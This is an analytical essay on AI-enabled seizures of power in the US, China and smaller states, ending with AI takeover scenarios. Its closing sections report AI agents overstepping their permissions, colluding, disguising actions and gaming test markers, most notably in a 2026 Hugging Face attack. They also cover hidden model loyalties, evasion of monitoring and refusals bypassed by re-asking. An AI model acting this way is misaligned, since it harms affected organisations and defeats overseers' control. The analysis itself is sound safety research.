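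The companies also proved more inventive than many people expected. In 2023 Pavel, Ke and colleagues reported in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* a consensus among the experts they consulted that China was highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI. Chinese firms have since become the American firms' main competitors. Most of DeepSeek's engineers trained in China, according to Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom*, so the Party can't assume that the country's AI talent comes from abroad. Travel curbs might even reduce that talent, because ambitious engineers may leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to be restricted.

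Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Even if these models trail the best American ones, releasing them gives up some power, because a company leader can't have exclusive access to a published model and officials can't recall it. Beijing has tolerated these releases so far, perhaps because they win users abroad. The Cairo Review suggests that American restrictions such as those of June 2026 make Chinese open models more attractive, since Washington can't switch them off.

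Local governments are another, weaker check. AI companies are spread across Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, and these cities compete with one another. Local officials want successful companies, so they may protect them from demands that would drive them elsewhere. In *China's Great Boom as a Historical Process*, Brandt and Rawski describe a political system in which leaders at every level rely on personal patronage networks, and a lasting tension between political control and economic progress. These networks make it harder for the central leadership to get what it wants, but they are unlikely to produce a rival to Xi, because the Party appoints provincial leaders and can move them.

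A Chinese company leader has many of the same means of seizing power as an American one, but much less opportunity. Their motive may be stronger, since someone who needs permission to take their children abroad has good reason to fear the state. In principle, they could plant a secret loyalty in a model before officials learned how to look for one. But the state could detain them on suspicion alone, and the courts would be unlikely to stop it.

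### When would Beijing take over a developer?

The Cairo Review lists five situations in which Beijing might consider harsher measures:

- a company becomes indispensable and resists official guidance, especially on military or security uses
- a model causes a serious safety or political incident
- there is a war or an acute crisis, most likely over Taiwan
- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on companies whose interests differ from the state's
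- the state loses control over computing power, for example because companies train models abroad

Even then, according to the article, the state would probably tighten licences, compel access and give companies direct instructions first, and take ownership only if those measures failed. China's move to full state control could therefore be almost invisible. An official could tell a company what to train next month while its name, owner and chief executive stayed the same.

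The fourth situation depends on the United States. Some Chinese analysts read the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a private company's values limit national security, while some American analysts think Chinese companies are already effectively state-owned. If each government tightens its control because it thinks the other has done so, both countries could reach state control sooner than either intended. A forecast of one country's sequence therefore has to account for the other's.

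The dangers also differ. An American government might intervene late and in a hurry, after companies had already gained too much power, while a Chinese government is more likely to steer its companies so heavily that they stop innovating. Heavy steering is less dangerous than late intervention if the worry is a company leader seizing power, but more dangerous if the worry is a head of state, because it gives that leader more control even while it slows the technology.

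### Xi and his generals

On 21 September 2026 China announced that it had removed two of its top generals over alleged disloyalty and corruption (Ruberry 2026, *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’*). One was Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior officer, whom many people considered Xi's most powerful ally in the army. Their fathers had been close. The other, Liu Zhenli, had run the military's joint staff. Both had been under investigation since January.

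Five of the seven people who joined the Central Military Commission in 2022 have lost their seats, according to The Free Press Journal's *Xi Jinping Cleanses High Command*. The commission commands all of China's armed forces. Only Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who rose through the military's anti-corruption body, remain. In late October the five seats were still empty, and dozens of relatively junior officers had moved into senior posts elsewhere (Okezone's *Pembersihan Militer Tiongkok, Jenderal Senior Sekutu Dekat Xi Jinping Ikut Dicopot* (2026)).

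The official notice accused Zhang Youxia of forming factions and of being "disloyal and dishonest to the party". This is weak evidence that he plotted anything, since the Party makes such accusations itself and nobody independent can check them. He may simply have taken bribes, or had too many protégés. It is better evidence that Xi doesn't trust even a family friend with command of the army, and strong evidence that Xi can remove such a person without provoking open resistance.

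The purges give Xi a stronger motive to automate the army, since a leader who suspects his generals would presumably like weapons that can't join a faction. He may also find it easier to make those weapons obey him. Engineers who build machines to obey the Party have to decide what the machines do when the Party's leaders disagree, just as American engineers would have to decide between the president and the courts. A full military commission could contradict Xi, but the commission has only two members, so an instruction to obey it is almost the same as an instruction to obey him.

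But the purges could also delay automation. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) says the vacancies have raised doubts about China's readiness for war. Inexperienced officers who fear an investigation may avoid large purchases of unproven weapons. Xi would also need people to build, test and maintain the machines. Those people could be disloyal too, and he might have to trust engineers he has never met rather than generals he has known all his life.

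Purges can also motivate a coup, because an officer who expects to be purged next has little to lose by acting first. Xi's position may therefore be most fragile in the years before machines can replace the officers he has frightened. The lack of open resistance so far suggests that this danger is small, although a plot would stay hidden until it failed or succeeded.

### Who gains inside the system?

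Xi gains at every stage if he can control whoever runs the technology for him. The companies gain money, computing power and public prestige as AI improves, but not independence. Their leaders could regain some bargaining power if one company became so much better than the others that the state could not replace it, though that is also the first of the situations in which Beijing might tighten control.

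While the state is extending its control, the security services probably gain more than anyone except Xi. They can help decide who travels, who is under suspicion and what companies must report. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) describes how the Party has relied on semi-private enforcers to distance itself from violence, and now controls society more through algorithms than through force.

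A security chief who controlled the surveillance software could also watch Xi's allies, or hide things from Xi himself. Security chiefs have threatened dictators before, because they know everyone's secrets. Xi might reduce this danger by using a separate AI system to monitor the security services, but somebody would have to run that system too. Xi would probably divide the work among rival agencies, as many autocrats have done with human spies.

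China's armed forces gain weapons but lose influence. The same would happen in the United States if machines took orders directly from the head of state, except that Chinese generals would have no court or legislature to complain to.

### Could China lose the race to advanced AI and still win in industry?

China is the obvious candidate for an authoritarian state that could lose the race to AGI but win in industry. On Forethought's podcast in January 2026, Davidson and MacAskill discussed why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion.

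China invests roughly 40% of its GDP, compared with a little over 20% in the United States. Suppose both countries fully automated production and each grew in proportion to the share of output it reinvested. Chinese output might then double every two years and American output every four. If the two economies started out equal in size and the United States automated two years earlier, China would catch up two years after it began automating. The Chinese government could also clear land quickly and ignore workers who objected to losing their jobs.

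China would also start with a larger industrial base. According to World Bank figures, its manufacturers add about 1.6 times as much value as American ones. China generates about 2.3 times as much electricity as the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in American ones. The earlier head-start formula can convert these ratios into time. If China begins with *k* times as much of something that doubles every *d* years, the United States has to start *d* × log₂ *k* years earlier to catch up.

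| What China has more of | Ratio to the United States | American head start needed if it doubles every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing output | 1.6 | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| Electricity | 2.3 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| New industrial robots per year | 8.7 | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |

An American lead of a few months in AI would not cancel any of these advantages. The robot figure probably exaggerates China's lead, because today's industrial robots mostly repeat fixed movements and would do only part of the work in an automated economy. Chinese firms make nearly all the world's humanoid robots, but Chatham House counted industrial robotics among the fields that American, Japanese or European firms still led in 2025.

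Computer chips are China's main weakness. An automated economy would need chips to run the AI that operates its robots, and American export controls limit China's access to the best chips and to the machines that make them. Chinese companies now hold 41% of the domestic market for AI chips, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by The Decoder, so China still buys more than half of its AI chips from foreign companies. The 41% share is progress, but a market share can rise because imports have fallen, even if total supply is inadequate.

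In the 2026 experiments at Apple, general AI models controlled robot arms better than specialist models did, which also suggests that China couldn't win in industry if it fell too far behind in AI. A robot with a poor model may be nearly useless, however cheap it is to make. China would need models good enough to run factories, though not necessarily the best ones. It seems quite likely to have them if American models are only months ahead, but not if automated research turns that lead into an enormous gap. A country that far ahead might also use its AI to hack Chinese factories or design much better machines.

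In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Davidson considers whether a single country could eventually produce more than 99% of global output. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, probably could, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop other countries from copying its technology. He thinks the most likely way is that the United States and its allies extend their controls on AI chips and outgrow authoritarian countries. He therefore takes seriously both that China could win in industry and that chip controls could prevent it.

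China would have its own trouble stopping others from copying its robots. It sells them worldwide, and foreign engineers can take them apart. To protect its lead, it would have to give up much of that trade, though it could sell robots and keep the factories that make them at home.

History also offers decent evidence that authoritarian governments struggle to make their people as productive as Americans. Apart from oil states, no country with a Freedom House rating as poor as China's or close to it has reached half of American income per head, according to an analysis in Lawfare's *Foreign Relations & International Law*. This is weaker evidence about total production, because China has about four times America's population and would produce about twice as much at half the income per head. People's productivity would matter even less if machines did all the work. Automation would also ease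 the problem of China's shrinking population, another obstacle to growth cited in the analysis.

Central planning failed in the past partly because planners didn't know what things cost or what people wanted. The podcast discusses whether advanced AI would make market prices less important. A listener replied that AI might calculate costs well, but would find it much harder to learn people's preferences without asking them to trade. This objection applies well to an economy that serves consumers, but less well to one that mostly builds machines and weapons, where the government is the main customer and knows what it wants.

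Winning in industry also needn't lead to military dominance. The podcast suggests that twice a rival's GDP could amount to 30 years of technological advantage, which is about how long an economy takes to double if it grows by 2.3% a year. But a larger economy isn't necessarily more advanced. China's economy is already larger than America's after adjusting for prices, but China isn't years ahead in chips. A country that doubled its output by building more of the same factories wouldn't gain decades of technology, though it could build far more drones. China's rivals also have nuclear weapons, and might have other advantages. A November 2026 episode listed in Forethought's *ForeWord* asks whether an American lead in space could make up for China pulling ahead on Earth, and suggests that SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is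 flying.

China could plausibly lose the race to AGI by a small margin and still win in industry, but probably not if it lost by a large margin. Its advantage in factories and power stations is clearer than any advantage from authoritarian government, since it would have most of these under a different political system too. A democracy that felt threatened could also raise its investment sharply, as the United States did in the Second World War.

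### The two countries side by side

The confidence levels below are judgements about each cell. They are lower in the later rows because those stages haven't begun anywhere.

| Stage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company-led development | Still the main stage in late 2026; company leaders gain most. High confidence | Companies build the models under close supervision, so their leaders gain less. High confidence |
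| State control | Began in part in 2026, mostly through vetoes, and probably grows; the president gains most. Moderate confidence | Began alongside the first stage and already goes further, usually without ownership; Xi and the security services gain most. High confidence about releases and staff, low confidence about training |
| Automated forces | Probably come before automated industry; the president gains and generals lose influence. Moderate confidence | Could come before or after automated industry; Xi has a strong motive, but the purges may cause delay. Low confidence |
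| Automated industry | Probably last, and slower to spread than in China; factory owners gain first. Low confidence | May begin before the army has automated, if Chinese models are good enough and chips are available; the state gains most. Low confidence |

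## Does the spread of AI create many smaller contenders?

AI is probably giving more people a chance to seize or keep power in a single country, but very few of them could go on to dominate the world. Models spread within months of their first release, but chips, money and armies spread much more slowly, if at all.

People who expect many contenders point to open-weight models. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3, then one of the best models in the world. Companies and governments would be able to customise it and run it on their own systems. If developers keep publishing the weights of models this good, a mid-tier actor could have nearly the best AI without building any. 80,000 Hours adds that the number of frontier companies could grow rapidly if progress came to depend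 less on expensive training and more on letting models think for longer.

People who expect few contenders point to the computing power needed to use a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Stead and Hobbs. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. If even China is that far behind, a small state or a militia has little hope of catching up.

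### How far behind are open-weight models?

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. (People can use a closed model only through its developer.) In October 2025 it had put the lag at three months. The May estimate relies on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. These scores are imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored about 152 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 158, but their error ranges overlap.

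The newest estimate of how far open models trail closed ones is about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and counted the days between a closed model first matching each open model's score and 3 December. The lag was 93 days for the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached first, and 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon Ergo. A lag measured this way grows every day until someone releases a better open model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out.

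Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. This matters a lot for seizures of power, because a company leader attempting one would use the private model. If a company keeps a model private for three months before selling it, a public lag of four months means an actual lag of seven months.

Public tests may also understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public with private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside suppliers, which may run them badly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used nine tests, including two that the developer couldn't have trained its model on, and put DeepSeek V4 about eight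 months behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability separately. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model of June 2026 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the networks. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025.

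AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from these results. It also says the results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, a newer open model, six to seven months behind in hacking. Epoch used a different set of tests, so this isn't good evidence that the gap has widened again.

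Open models can also lag much further behind closed ones in the hardest skills than they do on average. UK AISI and CAISI asked Kimi K3 to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never produced the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code they like, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. Someone who hoped to hack an army would need skills this advanced.

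Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten tries. An attacker who could keep trying would probably succeed eventually, but the simulated network has no defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. On a guarded network, the first failure might expose the attacker.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives a journalist's rough estimate that the lag might grow to nine months, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers are getting better at preventing distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. For now, the lag seems to be three to nine months, with no clear trend. It would matter much more if automated research sped up progress, since the same number of months would then be a larger gap in capability.

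### Why a copied model isn't a copied capability

The price of a given capability falls quickly. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. The drop was smaller from Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17 per task, to GLM-5.2, at $6.12. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models of up to a year earlier.

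Catching up also takes less computing power than leading. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained the May 2025 version of its R1 model with about an eighth of the computing power Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out three months earlier and has almost the same score.

But the total cost of using AI can rise even as each task gets cheaper, because people give the best models longer jobs and run more of them at once. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each attempt at a network attack. Each network attack attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2. At the same price, a plotter who used GLM-5.2 to do a million jobs of that size every day, in place of a few million officials and analysts, would pay about $17 billion a year. A large state could afford that, but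 hardly any mid-tier actor could.

The plotter would also need chips, and would prefer to own them because a cloud company can refuse or report a customer. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 1,100 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. Nvidia's Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes, so one copy of Ergo needs at least four chips, although that copy can do several jobs at once. Cheap power doesn't remove the need for chips. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that even China's abundant electricity can't make up for its shortage of advanced chips and memory.

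Even with enough chips, a plotter needs institutions that can act on what the AI produces. A model can work out which tax inspections would ruin the opposition's donors, but only if the country has digital tax records, and the plotter still needs reliable inspectors to carry out the inspections. A model can also plan the capture of a television station, but the plotter needs people to carry out the plan. Rich countries have more institutions that a ruler could misuse, but they usually also have more people who could object.

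### The smaller contenders

Regional powers have the most resources, since they already have armies, spies and money for chips. AI could improve their hacking and choice of targets, and let each operator direct more drones. An open-weight model also means they don't have to rely on a foreign supplier who might cut off their access. But their neighbours can download the same model, so any advantage would come from adopting it faster or having more chips.

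AI mostly helps the ruler of a small state by improving surveillance. Suppose a country has 5 million people, each of whom sends and receives 5,000 tokens of messages a day. At GLM-5.2's cost per token in AISI's network test, having the model read every message would cost about $11,500 a day, or $4 million a year. The real price might be several times higher, because developers usually charge more for new text than for text a model has already processed, but it would still be far cheaper than thousands of informers. The ruler would still need police to make arrests, but would know much better whom to arrest, including which police officers.

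AI may not make coups much more common in countries that already have many, because soldiers there have seized power without it. Many of them later lost power to another coup or had to give it up. If AI lets such a ruler detect the next plot early, someone who would once have lost power could keep it permanently. The spread of AI seems more likely to have this effect than to cause a wave of new coups.

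A second-rank company could take an open-weight model, give it a hidden loyalty and sell it to a government that can't build its own. This would be harder for it than for a frontier developer, because the government could hire someone with better AI to test the model. The company would also have less money: China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. The danger is greatest where a government buys all its AI from one local firm and doesn't test it.

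AI increases armed groups' power to destroy more than their power to rule. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, which a militia could afford. In August 2026, researchers at the company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

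Armed groups sometimes capture states, as Syrian rebels did in December 2024, but they rely on fighters to do it. AI might help them more after they win. Rebels who take a capital often have few people who can run a treasury or a power company, so they must bargain with the officials who can. If AI could do some of that work, the rebels might not have to bargain as much.

### One country or the world?

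80,000 Hours points out that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and that even the most powerful government doesn't make all the important decisions. The ruler of a mid-tier country starts much further from world domination than an American or Chinese leader. After taking over at home, this ruler would face foreign governments with better models, far more chips and larger armies.

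Stealing a frontier model would remove the lag, but the thief would still be short of chips. A small state might also use AI to develop weapons terrible enough to deter anyone from removing its ruler. That could protect a dictatorship for a long time, but it wouldn't make other countries obey.

Counting contenders may also overstate how independent smaller rulers are. If models spread but chips don't, whoever controls the chip supply can decide which rulers get to use AI on a large scale. An American president could reward friendly governments with computing power and cut off others. Twenty small dictatorships might then add to one large country's power, and a coup in that country could affect them all.

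### When does diffusion lower the risk?

The spread of AI lowers the risk when it gives capable models to people who can check whoever is ahead. Rival developers can do this by testing one another's models, which is partly why Forethought is wary of a single project. Courts, journalists and opposition parties could also use good models to follow what a government is doing. These checks require AI close enough in capability to the leader's to detect what the leader's AI is hiding.

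The spread of AI raises the risk when it mainly produces more attempts, or when attacking is easier than defending. An open-weight model makes both more likely, because nobody can withdraw it and users can train away its refusals. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past these refusals without retraining the model, by asking again.

But defenders can use the same models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

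Papadatos seems right about hospitals and about most governments of small states, which are slow to update their computers. Delangue's point applies better to large technology companies. Defenders can use the lag between closed and open models as what AISI calls a preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with open models. The spread of AI would therefore be safer if defenders got each capability first. Developers have some control over who gets access first. Z.ai, for example, initially gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

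A developer could also share its best model with rival companies, several ministries and a legislature without releasing the weights to everyone. This would provide most of the checks on power that a public release would, with fewer extra attempts to seize it, although the developer would still decide who got access.

### Twenty small risks and one large one

Many weak contenders can together be more likely to produce a seizure of power than one strong contender. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single leading actor has a 3% chance of seizing power each year, and that twenty mid-tier actors in different countries each have a 0.2% chance. If the twenty actors' outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 3.9%. Suppose also that a seizure by the leading actor has a 30% chance of ending in world domination, and one by a mid-tier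 actor has a 1% chance.

| | One leading actor | Twenty mid-tier actors |
|---|---|---|
| At least one seizure within a year | 3% | 3.9% |
| At least one seizure within ten years | 26% | 33% |
| World domination as a result of one year's seizures | 0.9% | 0.04% |

Together, the twenty mid-tier actors are more likely than the leading actor to produce a dictatorship somewhere, but the leading actor is more than twenty times as likely to end up ruling the world. If there were fifteen or fewer mid-tier actors, the leading actor would rank first in every row of the table.

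Diffusion could also make the leading actor less dangerous. Suppose it creates the twenty smaller contenders but cuts the leading actor's yearly chance from 3% to 1%, because rivals can check it. The chance of a seizure somewhere rises from 3% to about 4.9%, while the chance of world domination falls from 0.9% to about 0.34%. Someone who worries mostly about world domination should welcome that change, though people who live in one of the twenty countries might reasonably object.

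The twenty may not be independent, since they would all be using much the same models. If one release gave them all a new capability in the same month, seizures would tend to cluster. The chance of at least one in a given year would then be lower than 3.9%, but seizures might happen in several countries at once, and neighbours that could have helped reverse a coup might be dealing with coups of their own.

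## Could AI systems themselves become the leading candidate?

AI systems could become the leading candidate, but probably only after people have handed over to them most of the work that now lets people restrain a ruler. In late 2026, AI systems still depend on people for electricity and chips, and nothing they are publicly known to have done looks like an attempt to gain lasting power. But whenever a human candidate starts to rely on them, they gain more means of taking power. For example, if twenty minor rulers all use the same model, copies of it work inside twenty governments.

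### The same seizure with a different winner

Tom Davidson and his co-authors treat AI takeover and AI-enabled coups as closely parallel threats. In both, people build AI that is much better than they are at the skills needed to gain power, and the AI then seizes power. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned, meaning its aims differ from what its developers intended, and it seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup it does so for the small group that controls it.

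The means are therefore much the same, but the motive has a different origin. A president may act from ambition or fear, whereas an AI system's motive would have to come from its training, against its developers' wishes. Forethought points out that coups are a risk whether or not developers can give AI the aims they want. If they can, someone can make it serve him alone. If they fail without noticing, someone may attempt a coup with AI that only pretends to serve him.

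A company leader's opportunity would come before the AI's if, as Davidson expects, secret loyalties become feasible before AI systems can scheme for themselves.

### Who could still stop the AI?

The people who can refuse a ruler's orders could often also switch off the ruler's machines. A ruler who replaces these people with AI removes both checks. The table below is inferred from the four stages, on the assumption that each ruler automates as much as possible.

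| Stage | What AI systems might be running | Who could still stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Company-led development | Most AI research, including the testing of new models | The remaining staff, and officials who can cut off electricity or chips |
| State control | Surveillance, security checks and advice to the head of state | Officials who still check that advice, and soldiers |
| Automated forces | Weapons and much of the chain of command | Human units, technicians and power-station workers |
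| Automated industry | Factories, power stations and repairs | Possibly nobody |

A plotter who relied on AI would give up more protection against it than a lawful ruler would. He can't ask ordinary officials to supervise the machines that carry out his coup, because most officials would oppose it. If he later replaced his allies with AI too, he could become the only person able to notice that the AI had stopped obeying him, and he would be getting his information from the AI.

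AI systems that got rid of people before industry was automated would soon run short of electricity and spare parts. So until industry was automated, misaligned AI would have good reason to keep people working, and perhaps to keep a human ruler in office.

### A sudden takeover

*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* presents the case for an AI takeover by 2100 in four premises:

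- it is practically possible to build AI that could disempower humanity by then
- if it is possible, competition will lead someone to build it
- giving AI the right aims is hard and many actors may try, so some of this AI will be misaligned
- disempowering humanity would be useful to a wide range of misaligned systems

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all are true would be about 41%, and at 50% each it would be about 6%. These percentages are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on modest differences in confidence. The last two premises are the hardest to test in advance.

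In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the research organisation METR, describes how a takeover might begin inside an AI company. Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) would keep copies running on the company's computers without permission. They would recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more work, the hidden group would come to control the development of future AI systems. By then governments and armies might depend entirely on those systems. This resembles Kastner's story of a chief executive who quietly takes over, except that the AI systems take power for themselves.

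In August 2026, Cotra thought that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation like this. That isn't a prediction of a takeover in that time. One reader listed ways AI could then seize power, such as a sudden robot coup, and noted that most wouldn't be available so soon. A takeover that needs armed machines can't happen until someone builds them, whether an AI or a company leader attempts it.

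### A coup that passes into AI control

A plotter would probably avoid obviously misaligned AI and choose systems that seemed loyal. After a successful coup he might trust them even more, because they could have kept power but gave it to him. But this is weak evidence of loyalty, because disloyal AI would have done the same if it still needed people to run the power stations or a human figurehead to deal with other governments.

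It is hard to say who has taken over in such a case. The AI takeover should probably be dated to the moment when the ruler could no longer take back control, though he might go on giving speeches and signing treaties for years afterwards. In the middle stages, this route seems more plausible than a sudden takeover, because the human ruler supplies the legal authority and cooperation that AI systems lack.

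### Losing power gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose power to AI without anyone seizing it. They argue that companies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. For example, cultures that made their members stop working or starve used to die out. AI could remove the need for people's work. Companies would let AI make economic decisions, AI would produce most of what people read and watch, and a state could function well without listening to its citizens. Each change would make the others easier. People would end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes the paper.

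*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people may hand decisions to AI because it is more reliable. Each handover might be sensible on its own, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could object. The paper doesn't count delegation itself as disempowerment, since people can have real influence without supervising everything. A loss of influence becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to restore it.

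Kulveit and colleagues blame competition between companies and states, but competition may not be necessary. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), a single AI system required to serve human welfare could rationally end up in the same position, because a welfare goal gives the system little reason not to take away people's ability to overrule it.

The process could also begin while people are still doing the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in how people use AI today, predicts that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win on efficiency but their work doesn't reflect human values, important work could drift away from those values. The paper's findings concern individual users, though, and it acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues describe a more permanent and pervasive form of disempowerment.

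### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

Davidson replied to the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough. He thinks the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that each of these is about ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though developers have solved alignment.

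He argues that people would lose their wages but not their property. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax anything AI systems earned. People would also still choose what to watch and read. If AI content harmed some of them, others would see them doing badly and copy the people who had chosen better. Finally, only a few dozen people lead the most powerful states and AI companies. They could ask truthful AI systems where events were heading, and they are few enough to agree to stop.

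Defenders of the gradual account reply that owning something isn't the same as controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. AI that worked for a ministry might likewise serve the ministry rather than the minister. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, and people who lost their savings could no longer support themselves by working. Leaders might even knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they stay rich for a hundred years and AI gets everything afterwards.

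The British monarchy is a poor example of gradual loss of power, however. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and James II was deposed after defying Parliament. Later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to those two. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this objection more generally. He says gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, and thinks the anticipation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI arrives.

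Jedlička's view has some support from 2026, when officials blocked two models and companies paused training after alarming discoveries. But those were reactions to security scares, and a slow loss of influence might never produce an alarming incident.

Davidson also tried to make the strongest version of the argument himself. In this version, AI is only slightly misaligned and doesn't seek power. About 20 frontier companies compete, and hundreds of others adapt their models. People gain an advantage over others by letting AI pursue its own projects, even worthless ones. They adopt beliefs that justify this and stop wanting AI that tells them what they are losing. Those who still want the truth become a shrinking minority. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that slight misalignment would last, because millions of AI systems would be working on the problem.

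He seems right that the leaders of powerful states and companies would be hard to disempower gradually if their AI was honest with them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is much stronger for everybody else, so it gives more reason to worry that a few people will end up with all the power than that AI systems will.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, some of them attacked Hugging Face. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside what they were allowed to do, but joined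 anyway.

The agents were mostly trying to pass their tests. Many had unintentionally been given tasks that could not be completed by the permitted method. They had already worked out how to obtain the answers, but they expected a marker to check their method and were trying to learn from Hugging Face's systems how the marking worked. OpenAI did not check the method, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

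One agent that had been coordinating hundreds of others seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found nothing there to help with the tests. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would be unlikely to lose interest in a company it had just broken into.

Less reassuringly, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and in about 7% of the records the investigators examined, an agent had disguised its actions. The agents were trying to fool an automated marker, but the disguises could also have misled people. Training may partly explain the agents' cooperation, since an OpenAI researcher said the company had trained agents to work together in certain cases.

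The investigation's scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse. METR thinks a full investigation should examine this, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the group shut them down, so nobody knows what they would have done next.

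The three independent investigators took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also relied on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The report also appeared on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*. A reader there objected to OpenAI's terms and called for the access that American air-crash investigators get.

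Other developers had incidents too. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* lists several, and the most recent one below comes from Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

| When | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April to July | Anthropic | Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations from a badly configured test |
| May | Google | A Gemini model did the same to three real companies |
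| June | OpenAI | A research agent accessed an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics |
| July | Anthropic | A model sent police in Philadelphia a false anonymous tip about a homicide |
| Autumn | OpenAI | An agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them |

None of these cases shows an AI system seeking lasting power. The email scripts come closest, because secret access to messages would help a plotter. OpenAI thinks the behaviour may have come from training models to resist malicious instructions, but says it isn't sure. The known cases may be a small sample. Axios reported in September, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

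### How worrying is this?

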